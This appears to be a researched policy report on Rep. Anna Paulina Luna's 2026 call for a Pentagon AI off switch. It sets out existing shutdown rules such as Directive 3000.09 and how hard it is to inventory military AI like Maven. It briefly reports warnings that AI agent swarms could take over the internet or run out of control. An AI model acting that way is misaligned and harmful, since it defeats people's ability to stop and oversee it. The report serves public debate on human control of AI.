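# Rep. Luna's call for a Pentagon AI off switch: what it asks and what it would take

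## What Luna said and why she said it then

On 12 September 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican US representative from Florida, told Fox News that the Pentagon should build safeguards into the artificial intelligence (AI) in US defense systems so that people can switch it off. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the same interview Luna argued that only AI can fight AI, and that China would in effect control the world if it developed such AI first. Earlier that day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged developers to slow down.

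Rep. Anna Paulina Luna sits on the Committee on Foreign Affairs and the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and chairs a task force on declassifying federal secrets, according to her office's *About Congresswoman Luna*. House Oversight Democrats' *Military and Foreign Affairs (119th Congress)* also lists her on the Oversight subcommittee that deals with the military. The House Armed Services Committee, rather than either of these committees, drafts the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Luna can question Pentagon officials at Oversight hearings and, like any member, propose amendments to the NDAA. She cannot order the Pentagon to do anything, and what she says in a television interview is not binding.

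### The wording

Fox News carried the interview as video. The detailed written accounts come from Russian state media, which published Luna's remarks in Russian, Spanish and Chinese translation, not in her original English. The translations differ on important points.

The earliest is RIA Novosti's *Конгрессвумен Луна призвала Пентагон обеспечить возможность отключения ИИ* (2026), a news agency report published at 8:55 p.m. Moscow time. In its Russian quotation, Luna wants the Pentagon to ensure built-in safeguards in all the systems in the country's current defense, so that people can disable them immediately if they need to. RT en Español's *Congresista pide al Pentágono incorporar un "interruptor de apagado"* (2026) followed about three hours later and links to the Fox video. In its Spanish quotation, she also asks for safeguards built into the current defense systems, but only so that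 there is an *interruptor de apagado*, an "off switch". The quotation does not include "all" or "immediately", although RT's own summary of her remarks does include "immediately".

Three more reports appear to confirm the stronger version but add little evidence for it. RT's *В США призвали Пентагон предусмотреть возможность немедленного отключения ИИ* (2026) repeats RIA's quotation and credits RIA. Sputnik's *美国会议员呼吁五角大楼确保可以禁用人工智能的能力* (2026) has the same wording in Chinese, and Sputnik belongs to the same state company as RIA. Zvezda, the Russian Defense Ministry's television channel, went further in *В Конгрессе потребовали от Пентагона гарантий мгновенного отключения ИИ* (2026), whose headline has Congress demanding guarantees of instant shutdown. But Zvezda paraphrased this part of the interview, and in both translated quotations Luna says only "I want".

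| Account | "All" systems | "Immediately" | The word "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti, Russian | In the quotation | In the quotation | Added by an editor, in brackets |
| Sputnik, Chinese | In the quotation | In the quotation | In the quotation |
| Zvezda, Russian | In the paraphrase | In the paraphrase | In the paraphrase |
| RT en Español, Spanish | Absent | In the paraphrase | In the paraphrase |

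The last column shows how a quotation can change between outlets. RIA's editors put "AI" in brackets to explain which systems Luna meant, but Sputnik's Chinese version drops the brackets, so the word appears to be hers. "Immediately" may also have been added along the way, since a hurried translator could easily turn an idiom like "off switch" into a phrase about disabling things at once, and is less likely to have done the reverse. That is a guess, and the two outlets may also have quoted different sentences from the interview. Still, it is a reason to treat the Spanish version as the safer guide to what she asked for, and the Russian one as the most she may have asked for.

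If Luna said "all", every defense AI system would need an off switch, whether it guides a missile or sorts invoices, and the Pentagon would first need a complete list of its AI. If she didn't, the Pentagon could start with the systems that would do the most damage out of control and leave the invoice software alone. "Immediately" also sets a time limit. A program that summarizes documents can stop mid-sentence without harming anyone, but software steering an aircraft can stop safely only if a pilot or another program takes over at that instant. An immediate stop also leaves little time to ask a superior for permission.

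In both translations, Luna asks for safeguards that are built in, so a plan to cut the electricity from outside might not satisfy her. She is also talking about the defense systems the United States has now, which means changing equipment already in service as well as writing better requirements for the next purchase. She describes something close to what engineers would call a shutdown capability, the tested ability to stop an AI system on command, though she doesn't mention testing in either quotation.

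### What "systems" could mean

Luna did not name a system or program in any of the reported remarks, and modern militaries use kinds of AI that have little in common.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually built by a commercial company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, compete to build such models. Military staff might use one to summarize intelligence reports or write software. The model typically runs in a data center, which may belong to the company rather than the armed forces, so the person using it may have no way to stop it except by closing the window.

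An AI agent is a model with tools and permissions that let it carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. An agent asked to find a fault in a network can search the machines, write and run a program, look at the result and try again. Stopping the model does not undo what the agent has already done, and any program it started may keep running.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not have to contain a frontier model. Some guns that defend warships against missiles have been able to work this way for decades, using radar and fairly simple software. A frontier model that drafts memos is not a weapon, though an agent could in principle direct a weapon.

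Her remark about fighting AI suggests that she had agents in mind, or something like them. According to RT en Español, she said that only another AI can combat AI, and that it is not possible just to send someone with a machine gun to destroy it. Zvezda quotes a similar line, but about an AI that has gone out of control, a phrase missing from the Spanish. This affects her argument because the Spanish version could refer to an enemy's AI, while Zvezda's could refer to America's own.

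The remark presumably reflects a worry that software can copy itself and act on many computers at once, faster than people can respond, so that destroying one machine achieves little. That worry is reasonable for an uncontrolled agent on a network, but the remark is too broad as a general rule. People can disconnect a data center's power lines and cables, and other weapons can shoot down a drone. The remark is also in tension with her main request, because a military that depends on AI to fight AI loses part of its defense when it switches its own off.

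Luna's point about China limits her request. She wanted a way to stop AI that the military already uses, but in her reported remarks she did not call for American companies to build less of it. According to RT en Español, she said that the United States must compete, and that Beijing will control the world de facto if it is first to reach an effective capability. The report does not explain what that capability would be or how it would give Beijing control, so her prediction is hard to assess.

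### The days around the interview

According to Zvezda, Amodei's essay warned that the people responsible for AI models were falling behind the pace at which the models train themselves. Without preventive measures, he wrote, a "swarm" of AI agents could take over the internet within a year or even six months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His remedy was quite different from Luna's. RT en Español summarized it as slowing the advance of the models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Zvezda presented Luna's remarks as a comment on this appeal, which would explain why she answered a question about AI companies by talking about the Pentagon: she accepted that control might fail and turned to the place where failure could be most dangerous.

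Concern about AI was already growing before the essay appeared. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he was leaving the AI industry. RIA Novosti reported that he feared the race between companies was bringing the world to a point of no return and could end in catastrophe as early as the end of 2027. Evan Hubinger, who led work at Anthropic on stress-testing whether models behave as their developers intend, then put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, "AISN #81", gave his figure as above 10 percent and added that he judged current models low-risk. Neither warning was specifically about military systems, and Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate.

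The warnings were hard for politicians to ignore because rival companies joined in. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X that Amodei was right. In *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium over China threat*, Womack (2026) also named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those pushing for a slowdown.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered on 13 September. Womack reported that he rejected a moratorium on AI because China could overtake the United States, and that he proposed a meeting between technology leaders and Congress to discuss safety guardrails. Luna had taken a similar position the day before, supporting continued AI development with added protections, but her proposal was more specific: an off switch for AI at the Pentagon.

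President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026), published on 20 September, described the argument that followed in Congress. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he did not think Trump knew what he was talking about, but also warned against being "complete doomsdayers". Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, thought people were paying attention because companies do not normally voice concern about their own products. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said it was reasonable to expect some guardrails, but said China would win if the United States slowed down.

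Sheehy's combination is much like Luna's. It can appeal to a Republican because a shutdown capability addresses the fear of losing control without limiting what companies may develop, so supporters need not choose between Amodei's warning and Johnson's. But supporting one assumes that a danger exists, which is hard to reconcile with calling the whole matter a hoax.

### Luna's record on AI

Before September, Luna's best-known encounter with AI was an embarrassment over an amendment to the 2027 NDAA. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* reported that on 24 June 2026 a description of the amendment on the House Rules Committee's website turned out to contain a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". One of her staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer. The amendment was unrelated to AI and would have required the Secretary of Defense to designate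 the Pentagon's activities at the southwest land border as a named operation, according to the text reproduced in *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI* (Griffing, 2026).

Luna's explanation changed during the day. She first posted that her staff had used AI "to correct a draft text", according to Novak's *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill* (2026). She then deleted the post and wrote in a new one that AI had been used only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. Novak doubted that an office that uses a chatbot for summaries would use it only for that, but offered no evidence that a chatbot had written the amendment. A Washington Post investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), also reported that the stray text was in the summary.

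Luna told a reporter that submitting legislation written with AI was "actually not legal". But the Post's reporters found that neither the law nor House rules prevented staff from using AI to write legislative material, although House guidance did not allow a chatbot to finalize legislation. Luna was relaxed about AI in general, and told the Post that she preferred Grok and her staffer preferred Claude.

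None of this makes her an opponent of AI or bears on whether her request to the Pentagon was sound. Griffing mentions that she had also backed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes, but that bill concerns what people do with AI images and is unrelated to military control. The Fox interview appears to be her first prominent statement on stopping a military AI system.

### What followed

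As of early December 2026, no letter from Luna to the Pentagon, bill of hers on the subject or Pentagon reply to her has become public. She could have made an informal request privately. Her public statements give the Pentagon nothing specific to answer, because she set no deadline and did not say which systems she meant or who should have the power to stop them.

Earlier in the year, Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made a more formal inquiry about autonomous weapons in a letter to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon. Gallego's office published the letter, which requested answers to six questions by 26 June 2026, including how an updated Pentagon directive would prevent such weapons from hitting American troops and whether allied governments knew of those deployed on their territory. Such a letter cannot compel a good answer, but its deadline makes a failure to reply easy to see.

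Legislation was also a realistic option. In July, two other House members had introduced a bill that would impose a shutdown requirement on developers of the most powerful AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In the week after Luna's interview, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to use the defense bill to relax competition law for AI. Luna had filed a border amendment to the same bill in June.

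## What the Pentagon's own rules already require

Part of what Luna asked for had been Pentagon policy for more than six years when she spoke. A set of ethical principles from 2020 calls for the ability to turn off AI that misbehaves, and a directive that dates to 2012 has more detailed rules for weapons. The Pentagon wrote both and can change them without asking Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

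### The "governable" principle

The Secretary of Defense adopted five AI ethical principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Shutdown falls under the governable principle, which commits the Pentagon to building AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also includes the full text.

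Either disengaging an AI function or deactivating an AI system would satisfy the principle. Disengaging the function removes its control of a task while the equipment around it keeps running, whereas deactivating the system stops it from running at all. A pilot who takes the controls back from an AI autopilot has disengaged it, even if the program is still running in the background.

The principle covers the Pentagon's AI in general, so it is about as broad as the Russian version of Luna's request. But it applies only when a system shows unintended behavior. A commander might want to stop a system that is working as designed, for example because a ceasefire has begun or the enemy has learned to predict the system's behavior. Luna's request, at least in the Russian translation, would cover those cases too. The principle also doesn't specify who decides that behavior is unintended or how quickly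 the system must stop.

The principles still appear to be in force. The Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed them in May 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still treated them as the basis of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" approach in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called for an "AI first" fighting force in the AI strategy of January 2026. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the conditions that suppliers, the companies that build or host AI systems, place on their customers. That change restricts what suppliers can forbid but doesn't affect the Pentagon's own ability to turn a system off, and GAO reported no repeal of the governable principle.

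The Pentagon has had less success putting the principles into practice. In 2022 it set out 64 tasks meant to build them into each stage of an AI system's life. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO this was because the staff had other priorities. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports from the same audit that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the guidelines.

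This means the principle's existence is poor evidence that a particular system has a shutdown capability, although none of this evidence proves that the system lacks one.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a weapon

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The last known version took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented that version, told reporters that it "lays out requirements" and does not prohibit the development of any particular system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

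The requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous system, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot picked, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The clause most often cited as keeping humans in charge requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't by itself require any way to stop a weapon after launch. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and an officer who studies an area, chooses a weapon and decides to launch it has arguably exercised judgment even if nobody can call the weapon back. The directive's definitions support this reading because they include weapons with an operator override as one kind of autonomous weapon, which leaves room for weapons without one.

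Another clause comes closer to an off switch. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and any other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. For example, a drone sent to hunt radar trucks inside a ten-kilometer square for one hour would have to break off or get more operator input when the hour ran out. This is a kind of fail-safe, a design that puts a system into a predefined safe state when something goes wrong. It can work even when radio jamming blocks human orders, but the drone must detect that it has reached its limit. A drone with a false satellite position could leave the square and continue hunting. Even if the drone does break off an attack, its AI keeps running.

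The directive's closest equivalent to Luna's off switch is a requirement that controls show the operator the system's status and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Because the rule refers to "functions", a control that turned off target selection but left the steering on would qualify. The rule sets no time limit for deactivation. The directive also does not require a radio link that stays open after launch, so for some munitions the last chance to deactivate anything may come before firing.

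The directive's glossary contains one standard for speed. It defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators can step in and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The time limit therefore depends on the harm the weapon could do, not on a fixed number of seconds. It might be a fraction of a second for a gun firing at incoming missiles and hours for a slow underwater vehicle. This is probably a better standard than "immediately", which can be too slow for the gun and needlessly abrupt for the underwater vehicle. But it applies only to weapons that the Pentagon chooses to build as operator-supervised.

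The glossary also limits how cautious designers have to be. They must reduce the chance and consequences of failures to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, which does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that shut itself down at every doubt would be safe but could not carry out its mission. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the directive requires officials to verify that the Pentagon can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Reprogramming keeps the weapon in service, but it is unlikely to help while the weapon is misbehaving.

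### Review, exemptions and waivers

The directive's main control is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must pass before formal development and again before fielding, or entering operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first decision and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or missions change substantially.

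Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire on objects such as missiles and not on people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by firing only on objects;
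- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would presumably include some kinds of electronic jamming.

Under the second and third exemptions, a service that wants to avoid the senior review for a defensive gun has a reason to give the operator a way to stop it. Commanders then need specific approval to use the gun outside the exempt purposes.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review at the request of any of the senior officials who take part in it. The waiver clause covers the review and does not mention the design rules, so those rules still require a weapon rushed into a war to have deactivation procedures. But officials outside the service that wants the weapon use the review to confirm that those procedures exist, so a waiver removes much of the assurance that they do.

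Outsiders can't easily tell how often the senior review happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, seven years after the directive created it. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. This evidence is old, and it may mean that the Pentagon built only exempt weapons or that it reviewed others in secret.

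Luna wanted safeguards in the country's current defenses, but the senior review takes place before development and before fielding. The directive sets no timetable for adding deactivation controls to weapons already in service.

### What the directive does not cover

The directive covers only weapons. It does not apply to unarmed drones, chatbots that draft memos, tools that plan troop movements or models that predict which engine parts will wear out. The governable principle still applies to these systems, but there is no review like the directive's to check whether anyone has followed it.

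The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, including autonomous ones. Horowitz said other policies governed cyber systems and the Pentagon saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That may have been reasonable then, but by 2026 it was a gap for anyone who shared Luna's worry, because the Pentagon's most detailed rules on deactivation do not cover an AI agent out of control on a network.

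NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* went further and reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. That is too strong for weapons, since the directive requires tests of any AI inside them, but it is a fair description for AI outside weapons.

The hardest cases are programs that help choose targets but don't fire weapons. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out potential targets to an operator, so it covers such software when the software is part of a weapon. If the same software runs on a laptop at headquarters and sends its list to an artillery unit, the Pentagon could classify it as a planning tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own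 right. The case for this is strong, because an error in the target list can kill people just as an error in the missile can. But much ordinary military software might then need a senior review, and three busy officials could not review it all carefully.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to speed.

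That describes the emphasis well, but Trump's memorandum also requires that any AI the agencies adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Shutdown is an obvious corrective action, but an agency could also claim to comply by retraining a model or restricting its permissions. The new wording is broader than the governable principle about when people may intervene, since it doesn't depend on unintended behavior, but vaguer about what they must be able to do.

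The memorandum is much more specific about who must not be able to turn AI off. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This is compatible with Luna's request, because she wanted the Pentagon to control the switch. But it makes her request harder to meet where the Pentagon uses a model on a supplier's computers and the supplier is best placed to stop it.

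Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which put the deadline at about 3 September, nine days before Luna's interview. The order calls for AI that respects the chain of command and for a directive consistent with the rest of the memorandum, and it requires a review every year. It does not specifically mention deactivation.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as pending in July and urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten definitions that people routinely confuse. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version that it hasn't released. The 2023 text is the latest known version, and what a new one would require on deactivation is unknown. The senior review seems more vulnerable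 to change, since an official looking for barriers to rapid deployment would find two rounds of approval there. Dropping the deactivation procedures would be harder to reconcile with Trump's own demand for controllable AI.

The delay matters more because the Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation for it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

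### Policy and statute

That last remark shows why it matters that these rules are policy rather than statute. A directive binds people inside the Pentagon, who can face consequences for ignoring it, but the department's leaders can amend or cancel it at any time. A president can replace a memorandum, as Trump did with his predecessor's, and this one creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down, and only Congress can grant exceptions to it or let officials do so.

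Congress has so far legislated only on peripheral parts of the directive. Section 1061 of the NDAA for 2026 covers notification of waivers. It also adds provisions on legal reviews for lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Notification should make it harder to grant waivers unnoticed, but it doesn't make the deactivation rule law. Some lawmakers want to go further, and a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

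The table lists the executive branch's rules as last known. The officials who issued a rule, or their successors, could still change it even where the table shows no waiver clause.

| Rule | Systems covered | Does it require shutdown? | How fast? | Who can waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle, 2020 | All Pentagon AI | Yes, the ability to disengage or deactivate after unintended behavior | No limit given | No waiver clause |
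| Directive 3000.09, engagement limits | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Partly: end the engagement or ask an operator | When the weapon cannot stay within its limits | No waiver clause |
| Directive 3000.09, operator controls | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, procedures to deactivate functions | No limit given | No waiver clause |
| Directive 3000.09, definition of supervised weapons | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons | Partly: operators can end engagements | Before unacceptable damage | No waiver clause |
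| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Checks that the deactivation procedures exist | Before fielding | Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | AI across the national security agencies | Not by name: "corrective action" | "As needed" | No waiver clause for controllability |

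## Listing the AI systems that would have to be switched off

To apply any of these rules or grant Luna's request, the Pentagon must know which AI systems it has. In the fall of 2026, a complete list would have included chat tools for most of the workforce, commercial models on secret networks, targeting software, at least 100,000 agents and the AI inside weapons.

### The main groups

The chat tools on GenAI.mil have the most users. The Pentagon opened this portal to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025, at first with only Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it announced military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok (Fortune, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal. About half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil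 attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. Mazol was probably repeating the total from the end of August, since a portal can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is administrative, so an abrupt stop would mostly cause delays.

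Frontier models on classified networks are harder to count. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, leaving out Anthropic after a contract dispute. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), the companies are to deploy their technology at Impact Level 6, which handles information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which handles more restricted data. OpenAI builds models, as does SpaceX since it took over xAI, but Oracle mainly rents out computing power and NVIDIA is best known for chips, so a list that named only models could miss the companies whose computers run them.

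The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* mentions warfighting, intelligence and office work but names no system that would use the models. In July a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) raised the lack of information available to Congress and the public on how the Pentagon uses these tools. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), but those spending ceilings do not show where the models run.

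Targeting software has fewer users and much more serious consequences. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose and strike targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Maven's contract above $1 billion in 2025. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. Palantir and the weapons company Anduril also won $192 million in orders in September for TITAN, an Army ground station that processes sensor data for targeting, according to *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (Smith, 2026).

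AI agents are the systems most likely to multiply faster than anyone can list them. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that defense officials had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. Eight days later, the War Department claimed "hundreds of thousands". The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, and neither shows how many agents are still running. Many may also be simpler than the word "agent" suggests. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official complained in September that GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect the tools to their inboxes. If others had the same limits, some of the counted agents could be little more than saved instructions for a chatbot. Those need far less attention than agents that can change files or send orders, but the published totals don't separate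 the two.

Public data is weakest for AI inside drones, missiles and air defenses. The technology site 3DTested, citing Breaking Defense, described a plan to field more than 200,000 one-way attack drones by 2027. The first order was for 30,000 at roughly $5,000 each, or about $150 million. These drone totals can't be used as a count of AI systems, since a cheap attack drone may have a human pilot or fly to a set of coordinates. The site also lists Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for autonomous drone swarms.

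### Why "all AI" is hard to define

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, according to GAO. By that standard, a 1980s autopilot is AI. One definition in the NDAA for 2019 is also broad, covering any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight.

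The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends US warships, has been in service since 1980 and arguably meets both definitions. An order to switch off "all AI" over concerns about language models could therefore disable a ship's last defense against missiles.

A narrow definition would instead leave some AI systems off the list. An order covering only frontier models would stop ChatGPT but not the smaller image-recognition models that mark possible targets in drone video. An order covering only products that the Pentagon had bought as AI would miss models inside other software. A GAO review of federal purchases found that companies sometimes introduced AI when agencies had not specifically required it, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. The Army's $48.1 million contract with Palantir, reported by Terrill (2026) in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize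 ammo management*, could be missed because a supply officer might reasonably record it as logistics software. Suppliers can also add a model in a routine update after officials have finished the list. Stanley expects this to become normal. "AI is getting put into everything," he said in September, though his worry was that the Pentagon would run short of computing power.

In September 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which oversees AI across the department, issued a memo on common terms. Officials told GAO that they would base the AI terms on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Even with shared definitions, someone still has to decide whether the gun and the ammunition software belong on the list.

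That decision would probably be easier if the Pentagon judged software by what it can do instead of how it works. The list could start with anything that can select a target, steer a vehicle, alter data or send commands without a person approving each step. It could then add software that people rely on when they make those decisions themselves. The Phalanx would be on the list because it can fire without waiting for a person, and its entry could say that a crew must not switch it off during an attack. A spelling checker could stay off the list, however advanced its model. The second group is less clear, since officials would disagree about how much reliance counts, but they would at least be arguing about consequences.

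### One targeting tool, taken apart

Even a system that everyone agrees is AI may have no single thing to switch off. Maven is a good example because Palantir and the Pentagon have described it in unusual detail. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* brings together much of what they have said.

Maven contains at least two kinds of model. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around possible targets. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, answer typed questions, look for patterns in thousands of those detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir connects the language models through a separate layer of software, so in principle it can exchange one for another. But *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (Reuters, 2026) reported in March, citing a source, that replacing Anthropic's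 Claude would mean rebuilding parts of Maven. By 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was saying that the Maven work had moved to other suppliers "months ago" and that users were working with ChatGPT and Grok. The change took far longer than any emergency would allow, but it shows that Maven can keep working after a particular model is removed.

CSIS does not name a cloud host for Maven, and there may be more than one. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Marine Corps could use Maven only on the military's secret-level network until October 2026, but a new license lets all its commands use it on any network they can access. If separate installations of Maven serve those networks, stopping one would leave the others running.

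US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Some sources contain their own AI. Palantir has shown Maven taking in detections from another company's AI and passing them to an agent for analysis. If someone switched off Maven's own vision models, targets marked by an outside system could still appear on the map.

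The people and programs that use Maven's output are at the far end. Staff can pick a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available and order the strike in the same program. The Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is also extending Maven to logistics, supply and budget data. A shutdown meant to stop bad targeting could therefore also delay reports on equipment, such as how many trucks a unit has.

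The table lists some things "switch off Maven" could mean. The last two columns are inferences from these descriptions, because the Pentagon has published no account of an actual shutdown.

| What someone switches off | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The language models | Typed answers, summaries and suggested actions | Target detection, the map and strike orders |
| Maven's own vision models | New target markings from those models | Raw video, outside detections and targets already on the map |
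| One data feed | New information from that source | Everything else, with a gap that users may not notice |
| Maven on one network | All Maven functions for users there | Any separate installation and strikes already under way |
| One unit's accounts | That unit's access | Maven for everyone else |

Switching off the language models and the vision models would come closest to carrying out an order to "stop the AI but keep the map". Staff would keep the positions of friendly forces and the live video, which they need even more once they have to find targets themselves. They would also have to deal with the detections already on the map, because wrong markings stay there after the model that made them stops. A commander who suspects that an enemy has tampered with the whole platform would need to stop Maven on every network. The list has to record these parts separately, or an officer in a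 hurry may choose the wrong one.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon has tried to count its AI before, and in February 2022 GAO reported that the department's initial inventory contained at least 685 projects. The Army had about 232 and the Navy 215, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Most were still in research and development. Only 23 of the Army's projects and about 39 of the Navy's had reached procurement, roughly 14 percent of the two services' total. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that some projects were connected to major weapon systems, including the MQ-9 drone.

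The count is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, GenAI.mil and the May agreements. It was also incomplete at the time, as a second audit, published in March 2022, found that the inventory excluded classified activities. Officials said later phases would address this, but GAO found no overall plan for reaching a complete and accurate inventory. Leaving out classified activities would be a serious gap in a shutdown list, because Maven's targeting work runs on classified networks. Mazol has said that frontier models will also go into special access programs. Secrecy rules let only a few people know about these programs, so the official who keeps the list might not be allowed to know about every system that belongs on it.

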